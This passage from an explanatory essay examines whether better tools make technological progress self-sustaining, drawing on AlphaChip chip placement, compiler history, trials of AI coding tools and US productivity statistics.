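In the 2020s, companies began to use machine learning to improve chip design programs. The best-known example is AlphaChip, which Google researchers presented in *Nature* in 2021. They claimed that it could lay out a section of a chip in under six hours and that its layouts matched or beat those of human engineers.

AlphaChip decides where to put macros. No known method reliably finds the best arrangement of a large chip in a reasonable time, so all placement programs search for a good arrangement instead. AlphaChip searches with reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to increase a numerical reward. It divides the chip into a grid and places one macro at a time. After the last macro, a conventional method positions the remaining gates in clusters, and AlphaChip receives a reward based on wire length, density and congestion. A single reward for a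 long series of decisions makes learning inefficient, which *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) lists as a weakness.

Google has used the results in its products, according to AlphaChip's developers. In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) count 10, 15 and 25 AlphaChip layouts in three successive generations of Google's AI chip, the TPU, and seven more in its Axion processor. They say AlphaChip's lead over human experts grew with each TPU generation. They also describe a blind internal test in 2020, in which AlphaChip beat one commercial program 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with a few ties.

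In *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, chip-design researcher Igor Markov disputes the *Nature* paper's claims and criticises it for withholding important steps and most of the data needed to reproduce it. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) ran Google's published code on public designs and found that older methods did better. Goldie and colleagues replied that an earlier version of this test had skipped the pre-training on other chips, used about a twentieth as many programs to collect experience, stopped training too early and relied on outdated manufacturing processes. They also report that *Nature* investigated Markov's concerns and upheld the paper in an addendum.

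The revised test by Cheng and colleagues, whose latest version dates from 2026, addresses most of these objections. They started from Google's own pre-trained model, doubled the recommended length of training, used ten times as many experience collectors as before and added designs for a 7-nanometre process. One of their nine comparisons, a four-core processor called BlackParrot in a 45-nanometre process, gave these results:

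| Placement by | Wire length | Power | Computing used |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 33.2 m | 4,569 mW | 21,507 CPU-hours |
| Simulated annealing | 28.9 m | 4,512 mW | 896 CPU-hours |
| Commercial program from Cadence | 23.1 m | 4,429 mW | 2.6 CPU-hours |
| Human experts | 25.9 m | 4,470 mW | under 12 hours of work |

Simulated annealing, a search method from the 1980s, makes random changes and applies a gradually stricter test for keeping them. It produced shorter wires than AlphaChip in seven of the nine comparisons, while AlphaChip did better on total timing errors in six. The Cadence program produced the shortest wires in eight. Human experts beat AlphaChip in five of six cases on the larger designs.

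Neither side is neutral. Kahng helped develop one of the programs that Google claimed AlphaChip beat, and Goldie and colleagues point out that Markov works for Synopsys, which sells competing software. The public tests are stronger evidence because other researchers can repeat them, but they don't include the TPU sections on which Google bases its claims. Communications of the ACM quotes another critic, Patrick Madden, who argues that Google could settle the matter by running the public benchmarks itself.

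For the feedback loop, the size of the possible gain matters more than which method performs best. AlphaChip's BlackParrot layout used only about 3% more power than the best layout. Human experts needed less than 12 hours for each of these designs, whereas designing and verifying a whole chip takes months or years. Production designs may leave more room for improvement, but faster macro placement alone can't shorten a project by much.

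### Commercial tools and newer claims

Synopsys and Cadence, two of the largest sellers of design software, have added machine learning to their products. Synopsys's DSO.ai and Cadence's Cerebrus search the many settings of the synthesis, placement and routing programs, a job that engineers used to do by hand. Both companies advertise savings in power and working time. Independent checks are rare, partly because, as Goldie and colleagues mention, standard licences prohibit customers from publishing comparisons.

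Nvidia's cuLitho software is a more direct example of chips helping to make chips. It moves the computation of masks to graphics processors, which Nvidia said in 2023 could make this computation up to 40 times faster. This figure is also a vendor's claim and applies to one of the six steps.

Google reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve, an AI system that rewrites code, had found a way to simplify a circuit in a future TPU. That year Goldie and Mirhoseini founded Ricursive Intelligence, a start-up that aims to use AI to design the chips on which better AI will run. Only measured design times and chip performance could show whether this plan works. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* favours training placement programs on the layouts of human experts, which would keep human work as the standard.

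### Faster progress or less slowing

Kahng and colleagues tested, on a small scale, how chips would turn out without better design tools. They ran several releases of a leading placement and routing program, from 2010 to 2015, on the same three circuits. In a 45-nanometre process, layouts from the 2010 release had on average 13% more wire and used 9% more power than those from the 2015 release. That is an improvement of about 2% a year, far below the 35% growth in transistors.

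The difference was much larger in a newer 28-nanometre process. Kahng and colleagues report that, on one circuit, the 2010 and 2012 releases left more than 5,000 violations of the manufacturing rules and failed to produce a usable layout. The experiment covered only one program and small circuits, but it suggests that better tools helped mainly by making each new manufacturing process usable, without which growth would have slowed sharply.

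Faster design can also bring a one-time gain. Kahng and colleagues describe a US defence research programme that aimed to cut the design time of certain complex chips from years to months, and a hypothetical path for cutting design time from 130 weeks to 30. By their rule of thumb, a week of Moore's law adds about 1% to performance, so a company that saved 100 weeks would be about one doubling ahead. The next chip would keep that lead but not extend it, unless design times continued to shrink. A permanently higher growth rate would require the tools to keep improving fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty. From 1971 to 2014, the growth rate stayed level even with 18 times the research effort, so the tools did not improve fast enough to raise it.

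Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, think this could change if AI did all the thinking in chip research. They estimate a return to research of about 5, close to the figure from Bloom and colleagues' data, and attribute 60% of it, or 3, to human thinking. They double this to 6 because better chips also allow companies to train more capable AI models, then lower it to about 4 because the easier ideas are running out. That is well above the 1 needed for acceleration when AI supplies all the research effort. They call their paper a rough research note, and put the probability of acceleration from chip technology alone at about 65%.

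Progress did not sustain itself in the past, but it might in the future with the same return of 5, because AI researchers, unlike human ones, run on chips. But the estimate assumes that more thinking remains useful even if the number of experiments doesn't grow with it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* acknowledges that research also needs physical experiments and tinkering, and a factory takes weeks to produce each test chip, however quickly an AI system designs it.

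## Compilers and other tools for writing software

A compiler is a program that translates a programmer's code into instructions a processor can carry out. Unlike a new chip, a new compiler doesn't need a factory, and programmers can build one within hours on the computer that runs the old version. If proposition 3 is right that better tools alone can keep a technology growing, this should be easiest to see in software.

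Backus, Beeber and colleagues built FORTRAN, one of the first widely used compilers, for IBM's 704 computer and described it in *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (1957). The compiler read each statement, worked out the order of the arithmetic and removed duplicate work, so if a formula contained B/2 twice, the finished program computed it once. It first wrote instructions for an imaginary machine with plenty of index registers, which keep track of positions in a table, and then adapted those instructions to the 704's three index registers. Backus and colleagues explain that most of the compiler's complexity came from trying to match the speed of hand-written programs.

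### How a compiler compiles itself

Many compilers are written in the language they translate. Another compiler has to translate the first version, or somebody has to write it in the processor's own instructions, but after that each version can translate the next. Programmers call this bootstrapping, the word Engelbart used for his broader strategy.

Suppose the authors think of an optimisation that makes programs run 20% faster, and add it to the compiler's source text:

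1. The old compiler translates the new text into copy A. Copy A produces faster programs but is no faster itself, because the old compiler made it.
2. Copy A translates the same text into copy B, which produces the same programs as copy A and also runs 20% faster.
3. Copy B translates the text once more and produces an exact duplicate of itself.

GCC is a widely used free compiler that can compile itself. GCC's developers build it three times, using each copy to compile the next, and look for a mistake if the last two copies differ. Those copies should be identical, so compiling the compiler with itself gives one gain and then stops. A faster compiler applies the same rules in less time, but somebody still has to think of the next optimisation, and the compiler helps with that only by shortening the wait between attempts.

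Using a compiler to compile its own source code can also preserve unwanted code. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a compiler that adds a backdoor to the program that checks passwords. Whenever this compiler compiles a clean copy of its own source code, it adds the same trick to the new compiler.

### What FORTRAN saved

According to Backus and colleagues, preparing the program accounted for about two-thirds of the cost of solving most scientific problems on a large computer. They hoped to cut the work of coding and debugging to less than a fifth of what it had been. The attempt took two and a half years and 18 person-years of work.

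"The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System" (1957) describes a programmer who had taken a one-day course in FORTRAN. In four hours he wrote 47 statements, which the IBM 704 translated into about 1,000 instructions in six minutes. The program gave a wrong result, so he found his mistake, fixed it and compiled the program again. He estimated that coding the job by hand might have taken three days, plus an unknown time for debugging, and would not have made the program noticeably faster.

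By one man's guess, and assuming eight-hour days, FORTRAN made the coding of one job six times as fast. Backus and colleagues warn that such examples are poor evidence when the people who built a system choose them. If the saving was typical, the compiler would have saved the 18 person-years it took to build after roughly 1,800 jobs, and IBM could copy it for every customer with a 704. But the total cost of solving a problem fell by a smaller proportion than the cost of coding. Preparation made up two-thirds of the total, so even if all of it had shrunk to a fifth, the total would have fallen by only a little more than half.

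### Proebsting's law

Once programmers had compilers, researchers worked on making the translated programs faster. In 1998 Todd Proebsting suggested that their work doubles the speed of typical programs only every 18 years. He compared a program's speed with the compiler's optimisations switched on and off. He assumed that the optimisations made programs about 4 times faster, which is two doublings in 36 years of research.

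*On Proebsting's Law* (Scott, 2001) measured how much compiler optimisation speeds up standard sets of programs. Optimisation made programs that mainly use whole numbers 3.3 times as fast on average, and scientific programs 8.1 times as fast. Spread over the 45 years since 1955, these gains are just under 3% and just under 5% a year, respectively, while hardware was improving by 60% a year.

The result for whole numbers is probably too low, because Scott's compiler still used some clever techniques with its optimisations switched off. The scientific result is less reliable, because he used a different compiler for the unoptimised programs. A more direct test is to run an old and a new compiler on the same machine. *On Proebsting's Law* (2022), a blog post with the same title as Scott's paper, did this with versions of the LLVM compiler from 2010 and 2020. Code from the newer version mostly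 ran 10–20% faster but took about twice as long to compile.

| Test | Gain in speed | Years | Years per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proebsting's assumption | 4-fold | 36 | 18 |
| Scott, whole-number programs | 3.3-fold | 45 | 26 |
| Scott, scientific programs | 8.1-fold | 45 | 15 |
| LLVM, 2010 and 2020 | 10–20% | 10.5 | 40–76 |
| Racket, one small program | 15.7-fold | 17 | 4.3 |

The LLVM test used code that its author had already tuned by hand, which left the compiler less to improve. The rate in the last row, from an informal test of the programming language Racket, is much higher, probably because the early version optimised very little. None of these tests measures research effort, so they can't show the return to research. But the gains are so small that faster programs can hardly have done much to speed up compiler research.

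Speed may also be the wrong measure of what compilers contribute. Scott cites the computer scientist Bill Pugh, who argued that optimisation matters most when it lets programmers use convenient languages without a large loss of speed. Proebsting suggested that researchers concentrate on programmer productivity instead.

Programmers have been willing to give up speed. In a 1995 article, Niklaus Wirth, the designer of the language Pascal, popularised the remark, now called Wirth's law, that software gets slower more rapidly than hardware gets faster. He blamed rapid progress in hardware, which hides waste, and customers who don't distinguish essential features from pleasant ones. Wirth's law is a complaint rather than a measurement, and taken literally it would mean that users wait longer every year. But it does describe a real choice, because companies can use faster hardware to run more features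 or code that is quicker to write, instead of making programs faster.

### Essential and accidental difficulty

Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, explained why better tools bring limited gains. His 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet* divides the difficulty of programming into two kinds. Essential difficulty comes from the problem, and includes deciding exactly what a program should do and making its many parts fit together. Accidental difficulty comes from the tools, such as having to write 1,000 instructions where 47 statements would do. Brooks predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade.

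The argument is simple arithmetic. If a perfect tool removed all accidental difficulty and left the rest unchanged, then:

largest possible gain = 1 ÷ (1 − accidental share of the work)

A tool can make programmers ten times as productive only if at least 90% of their work is accidental, meaning that it comes from their tools and methods rather than from the problem itself. Brooks credited languages such as FORTRAN with at least a fivefold gain, which implies that at least 80% of the work was accidental before them. Each such gain leaves less accidental work for the next tool to remove.

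Libraries, which are collections of ready-made code, save programmers essential work as well as accidental work. A programmer who uses one to encrypt messages or read a database relies on a solution that someone else has already designed. Brooks anticipated this apparent counterexample, and considered buying software instead of building it one of the most promising ways around the essential difficulty. His reason was that the cost of software is in developing it, and a second user adds almost nothing (an example of proposition 1).

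Open-source software, which anyone may copy and change, removed even the purchase price. Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimated in 2024 that companies would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software if open-source software didn't exist. Companies would probably make do with less software instead, so the estimate measures the cost of replacement better than the gain in productivity. Open source also grew over several decades, so it doesn't refute a prediction about one decade. Libraries are a real feedback loop, but people wrote and maintain them, so a company that uses a library saves its own effort by relying on theirs.

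Version control systems such as Git record every change to a program and let many people work on it at once. They save programmers a good deal of copying, comparing and repairing, but programmers still have to agree on how the parts should work together, a difficulty Brooks counted as essential.

Brooks's distinction between essential and accidental work is hard to test strictly, because nobody records working time under those two headings. After any large gain in productivity, a defender of Brooks can say that the work it removed must have been accidental.

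### Measuring programmers over decades

Counting lines of code is a misleading way to measure programmer productivity. The FORTRAN programmer who wrote 47 lines instead of 1,000 would count as far less productive, even though the result was the same. Function points avoid this problem by counting what a program does for its user, such as the inputs it accepts and the reports it produces.

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Productivity over Time* (2005), by Premraj, Shepperd and colleagues, is one of the longest studies of this kind, covering more than 600 projects that Finnish companies had carried out since 1978. It found that productivity improved markedly over the whole period, but less from the 1990s on. The companies were not a random sample, and function points measure little of how good a program is or how difficult it was to design.

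Price records are limited evidence of whether programmers have become more productive. Packaged software has a market price, but statisticians have to estimate how much better each version is than the last. Software that a company writes for its own use has no price, so US statisticians have valued it largely by programmers' wages and other costs. A price index built from wages doesn't fall when programmers get more done in an hour, so it can't be used to measure changes in their productivity.

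These records are consistent with large gains, but they can't show that better tools caused those gains, or that progress would have continued with a constant number of programmers. AI coding tools are easier to study because researchers can observe the same people working with and without them.

### AI tools in trials and surveys

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%, according to METR's report on its follow-up study (METR, 2026). The developers did not notice the slowdown, and their estimates of AI's effect on their time were on average 40 percentage points too favourable.

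The follow-up began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero (−38% to +9% and −15% to +9%).

METR considers these results unreliable and the true time savings probably larger, because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30–50% held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took.

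METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. But when METR asked in three different ways how much more *value* respondents produced, the median answers were only 1.4 to 2 times. METR attributes the gap to people using AI for tasks that would otherwise not have been worth their time. For example, a researcher might build an interactive display of her data in an hour instead of a week, even though her project hardly needs one.

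Even the value figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier overestimates, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions about value. METR could inspect public results from two of them and is confident that both exaggerated. Exaggerated reports would also affect the wider argument, because Cunningham and colleagues use engineers' reported gains to estimate how strongly AI speeds up AI research.

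### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records from a medium-sized software company instead of people's estimates. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to a program, which a colleague usually reviews before they are merged (added to the program). The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

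Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. To separate the effect of AI from other changes at the company, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Adoption itself added about 12%, and most of the gain came with months of use. Two other statistical methods gave smaller average effects, one of them too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

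The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the developers did not reach the target simply by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer working time explains at most a fifth of the gain. But He and colleagues could not measure how useful the added code was. The company was also an unusually favourable case, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects. In code repositories created since 2022, adoption raised output by 44%. In older ones, the estimated increase was 12%, which could be due to chance.

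Producing more code also took more money and computing. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on Claude Code, one of the AI tools, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold.

The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold from early 2025, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The company responded by giving much of the reviewing to AI as well. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. People also approved more changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, though hidden defects might take longer to appear.

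### From lines of code to finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed software work through all its stages. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share and manage code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: automatic completion, agents that work under a developer's supervision, and agents that work alone.

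| Stage | Output relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The developers chose when to adopt AI, so they might have done so just as they became busier. Demirer and colleagues found no difference in trends before adoption and also ran the same analysis on tools without AI, but these checks can't rule out the problem entirely.

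They explain the shrinking gain with a model in which every stage combines material from the stage before it with new effort, such as checking, coordination or design. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like frames and wheels in a bicycle factory. Demirer and colleagues estimate 0.25, so additional code is a poor replacement for the effort of checking it. If the incoming material increases by a factor *A* while the effort at the next stage stays the same, output rises by this factor:

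gain = (θ × *A*^(−3) + 1 − θ)^(−1/3)

θ is the initial elasticity of the stage's output with respect to the incoming material. The exponents follow from the estimate of 0.25. For two invented values of θ, the formula gives:

| θ | Twice as much code | Ten times as much | Unlimited code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.21 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.9 | 1.68 | 2.15 | 2.15 |

With a θ of 0.5, even unlimited code raises output by only 26%, and doubling the code achieves most of that gain. The gain shrinks again at each later stage. This is Brooks's limit in a different form, and it explains why a modest tool for reviewing or releasing software can be worth more than a powerful one for writing it. The model somewhat overestimates the loss because it holds human effort fixed, when developers can use the time they save on writing code to review it.

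Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps rose overall from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them, and the data are consistent with both explanations.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

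The gain shrinks less when a computer can do the checking. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes an extreme case. Sumner created Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. It consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers have to manage much of the memory themselves, and memory mistakes kept causing crashes. The Rust compiler rejects many such mistakes before a program runs. Sumner estimated that translating Bun into Rust would take a small team a year, during which users would see no improvements.

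In May 2026 Sumner had Anthropic's AI model Claude translate the code from Zig to Rust in 11 days. He first spent about three hours working out with Claude how Zig patterns should look in Rust, and tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. One instance of Claude translated each file, two others looked for errors, and a fourth corrected them. The first full run failed within minutes because the instances interfered with one another's changes, so Sumner had their instructions rewritten. Later, 64 instances worked in parallel. Once they had translated the files, Claude fixed the errors the Rust compiler reported and then worked through the failing tests. Willison (2026) puts the cost at about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

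Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and nobody tested his estimate of a year. The task also suited AI unusually well. The old program specified exactly what the new one should do, and Bun already had a test suite with a million checks that worked for either language. People had solved most of the essential difficulty during the previous five years, leaving mostly accidental difficulty.

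The port also closes a small feedback loop, since Claude Code runs on Bun. Willison reports that Claude Code has used the Rust version since 17 June and now starts 10% faster on Linux. As with a compiler that has compiled itself, the tool became somewhat faster, but the underlying model's programming ability did not improve.

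## Computers in national productivity statistics

If computers sped up all production and research, a country would produce more with the same labour and capital, and the gain would appear in its national accounts. In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (quoted in Reed College's *Case of the Day*). IBM had been selling its personal computer since 1981, but US productivity had grown slowly since about 1973. Economists call this mismatch the Solow paradox.

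### How growth accounting works

Nobody can measure the technology of a whole country directly, so economists work out its effect from what is left over. They multiply the growth of labour by labour's share of national income, do the same for capital, and subtract both results from the growth of output. The remainder is total factor productivity. Reed College gives the results that Edward Denison, a pioneer of the method, obtained for the United States:

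| Period | Output growth per year | Points from labour | Points from capital | Total factor productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–1973 | 3.89% | 1.46 | 0.77 | 1.66 |
| 1973–1982 | 2.61% | 1.86 | 0.67 | 0.08 |

Newspapers usually report labour productivity instead, which is output per hour of work. It also rises when workers get more equipment. Computers can raise labour productivity through three channels:

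1. Computer makers get more computing power out of the same labour and capital.
2. Other industries buy more computers because the price has fallen. Growth accounting counts this as extra capital, not as total factor productivity.
3. Those industries become more productive than the extra equipment alone would make them, for example because they reorganise their work or do better research.

If computing sped up research throughout the economy, the effect would appear mainly in the third channel.

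### The revival of 1995 to 2004

Labour productivity grew by about 1.5% a year from 1987 to 1995, according to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, an analysis from a Washington think tank. From 1995 to 2004 it grew by roughly 3% a year. The economist Dale Jorgenson estimated how much of the growth in total factor productivity came from information technology (IT):

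| Period | Points from IT | Points from other sources | Total factor productivity growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–1973 | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.92% |
| 1973–1990 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.25% |
| 1990–1995 | 0.25 | −0.01 | 0.24% |
| 1995–1999 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75% |

His figures for the early decades are lower than Denison's because the two men measured labour and capital differently. Between the last two periods, productivity growth rose by 0.51 percentage points, of which IT-producing industries account for 0.25. Jorgenson's *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age* likewise attributes nearly half of the surge to these industries, which make up less than 5% of national income. The remaining 0.26 points came from other industries, and computers may not have caused all of that increase. IT contributed more to output growth through investment. Growth in capital added almost one percentage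 point more to output growth than it had before 1995, and more than half of that increase came from investment in IT.

Jorgenson traced the revival to computer chips. Around 1995, growing competition led manufacturers to release a new generation every two years instead of every three, and for a time microprocessor prices fell by more than 90% a year. He warned that this acceleration might be temporary. Productivity growth did slow after about 2004. It averaged 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019 (official figures in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026*, 2026), about the same as before the revival. If the revival had been a self-sustaining acceleration, growth should have kept rising.

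### Why a fast technology can barely move the total

An industry's contribution to national productivity growth is roughly its share of output times its own productivity growth. An industry with 3% of output and 20% annual productivity growth adds 0.6 percentage points a year. If productivity in the other 97% of the economy grows by 1% a year, national productivity grows by about 1.6%.

The share changes too. As productivity rises, the industry's products get cheaper, and its share of spending grows only if customers increase their purchases by more than enough to make up for the lower price. This depends on the elasticity of substitution between its products and everything else:

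spending ratio = starting ratio × (relative price)^(1 − elasticity)

The spending ratio is spending on the industry's products divided by spending on everything else. In this example, the relative price falls to about a forty-fifth of its starting value in 20 years, with growth compounded continuously:

| Elasticity of substitution | Industry's share after 20 years | Its contribution to growth | Growth of the whole economy |
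|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.1 points | 1.1% |
| 1 | 3% | 0.6 points | 1.6% |
| 1.5 | 17% | 3.4 points | 4.3% |

In the first row, the industry improves as fast as ever but hardly raises overall productivity any more, because people spend almost all their money on things that improve slowly. The economist William Baumol described this effect in the 1960s, and it is now called Baumol's cost disease.

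Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, studied 89 categories of US consumer spending from 1929 to 2012. Categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose share of spending, but the shift slowed total growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. Six IT categories, including telephone and internet services, gained share while their prices fell. However, he found no consistent evidence that demand for them responds to price strongly enough to explain the gain.

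### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Nordhaus defines an economic singularity as the point at which economic growth exceeds 20% a year. In his model, the economy produces output from labour and information capital, meaning computers and software. If the elasticity of substitution between them is above 1, information capital accounts for a growing share of production. Because the economy produces this capital itself, growth accelerates. If the elasticity is below 1, labour becomes the bottleneck, and further progress in computing eventually makes almost no difference.

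In one simulation, the elasticity is 1.25, the amount of labour is fixed and capital improves by 10% a year. Growth becomes explosive only after about 70 years. An economy on this path could look ordinary for decades, so Nordhaus looked for earlier signs in US data up to about 2015:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1 | It is close to 1 | Ambiguous |
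| Productivity growth rises | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Failed |
| Capital's share of income rises | It rose by almost 0.5 points a year after 2000 | Passed, about 100 years away |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | It fell slowly relative to output | Failed |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | It did, although the share of computers recently fell | Passed, more than 100 years away |
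| Unrecorded progress in IT raises productivity in other industries | There was no broad rise | Failed |

The dates come from extending past trends until capital reaches a share of about 80%, where growth takes off in the simulation. They are weak forecasts, because an accelerating process would not follow the old trend. One participant in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* also objects that Nordhaus relies on little data from a short period and on a very specific model.

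The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) updates three of the tests and adds other indicators. It drops the comparison of capital with output because widespread automation could eventually let each unit of capital produce more, so a falling ratio of capital to output would not clearly mean the test had failed.

The July 2026 update finds no decisive evidence of a transformation in its 12 indicators. Growth in output, labour productivity and total factor productivity is within the range expected from data up to 2019. Only two indicators count as strong evidence, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business capital, and both continue trends that began before today's AI.

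The indicator closest to proposition 3 is the share of each dollar spent on electronics that goes to capital instead of labour, counted across the whole supply chain. At 100%, machines would be making electronics without any human work. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab finds that this share is flat or falling slightly.

### What ten times the computing power buys

National totals can't show how much an individual user gains from a faster computer. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, estimated this for five tasks from records of performance and computing power:

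| Task | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation in performance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting temperature three days ahead | Error smaller by 0.33°F | 94% |
| Predicting how proteins fold | 6.7 points on a 100-point accuracy scale | 87% |
| Finding oil offshore (BP) | Success rate higher by 43 percentage points | 85% |
| Playing chess | 242 Elo rating points | 88% |
| Playing Go | 246 Elo rating points | 49% |

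Each tenfold increase in computing power improves results by about the same amount, so exponential growth in computing power brings only linear progress. In weather forecasting, halving each side of the blocks into which a model divides the atmosphere takes eight times as much computation, because there are twice as many blocks in each of three dimensions. In chess, if each side always had ten possible moves, looking four moves ahead would mean checking 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead would mean checking a million. The US weather agency NOAA increased its computing power by about 48% a year, or tenfold in roughly six years. The average error of its three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017.

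Whether chess programs improved linearly depends on the scale. Elo ratings are logarithmic, so a lead of 242 points always means odds of about four to one. The programs' linear rise in Elo was therefore an exponential rise in their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

The estimates vary in quality. The one for protein folding rests on five data points, and the one for oil rests on a single company, BP. BP's success rate at a given level of computing power fell by 14 percentage points a year as the easy wells ran out, so part of its new computing power only made up for harder exploration.

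The shares of variation explained may also overstate the contribution of computing power, because algorithms improved over the same years and a simple correlation may not separate the two effects. Thompson and colleagues argue that engineers' experiments show that computing power causes better performance. But they also cite a finding that a modern chess program could have played at world-champion level on a single ordinary processor from 1994, which suggests that better algorithms explain more than the remaining 12% of the variation.

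### Missing output and slow reorganisation

One reply to the Solow paradox is that computers did raise productivity but statisticians missed the gain. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, made this argument in 2015 about the products of Silicon Valley. The statistics do miss some output. Nordhaus accepts that official figures understate growth in several sectors and gives mobile phones as an example. Jorgenson calls software prices a "statistical blind spot" because the price indexes for everything except packaged software are based on wages. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer problem with cloud computing. When a company rents computing power and software instead of buying them, the accounts record a running cost and no investment.

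Such errors can shift growth from one industry to another without reducing the national total. If statisticians underrate an improvement in computer chips, a carmaker that uses the chips appears to produce more from the same inputs, so the gain is counted under cars instead of chips. Only underrated improvements in final products, such as phones that consumers buy, are missing from the total. Nordhaus therefore looked for unexplained productivity growth outside IT and found no general increase up to 2014. A constant error also couldn't explain the slowdown after 2004. For error to explain it, statisticians would have had to miss about 1.5 percentage points more annual growth than they did during the revival.

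The other reply is that companies need time to learn to use new technology well. They took decades to do so with steam engines and electric motors, as Reed College points out, partly because the machines themselves needed improving. Bontadini and colleagues argue that AI too will bring its full benefits only after companies have redesigned their procedures and trained their staff. National accounts treat much of this preparation as a cost. Measured productivity can therefore be low during the preparation and rise later, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve.

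The 14 years between the launch of IBM's personal computer and the revival fit this explanation, as does the rise in productivity outside the IT-producing industries after 1995. But a delay of unknown length fits almost any period of slow growth. Reorganisation also raises productivity only once, so growth speeds up during the change and then slows again. This could explain why the revival ended, but it would not make progress self-sustaining.

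### The figures for 2025 and 2026

The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued in February 2026 that AI had begun to raise productivity. He estimated that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, up from an average of 1.4% over the previous decade (Fortune, 2026). Government statisticians had just cut their estimate of new jobs in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while output was still growing at a healthy rate. CME Group reports that the first official figure for productivity growth in 2025 was 2.2%, lower than his estimate and down from 3.0% in 2024.

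Productivity rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). In that quarter alone, it rose at an annual rate of 3.6%, a preliminary figure reported by The Tribune. Since the end of 2019, it has grown by an average of 2.2% a year, faster than the 1.5% of 2007–2019 but slower than during the revival of the 1990s.

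Productivity figures for a single quarter are unreliable evidence. Statisticians first put growth in the second quarter of 2026 at 1.4% and later raised it to 2.1%. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) also raised its estimate of average growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%, because people had worked fewer hours than it had thought.

CSIS disputes the comparison with the 1990s. Rising output drove that acceleration in productivity from its first year, whereas the gains of 2022–2025 came with falling hours worked, as in the recession year 2009. The third quarter of 2026 looks different, since output rose at an annual rate of 3.7% and hours by 0.1%, but preliminary data for one quarter can't settle the dispute.

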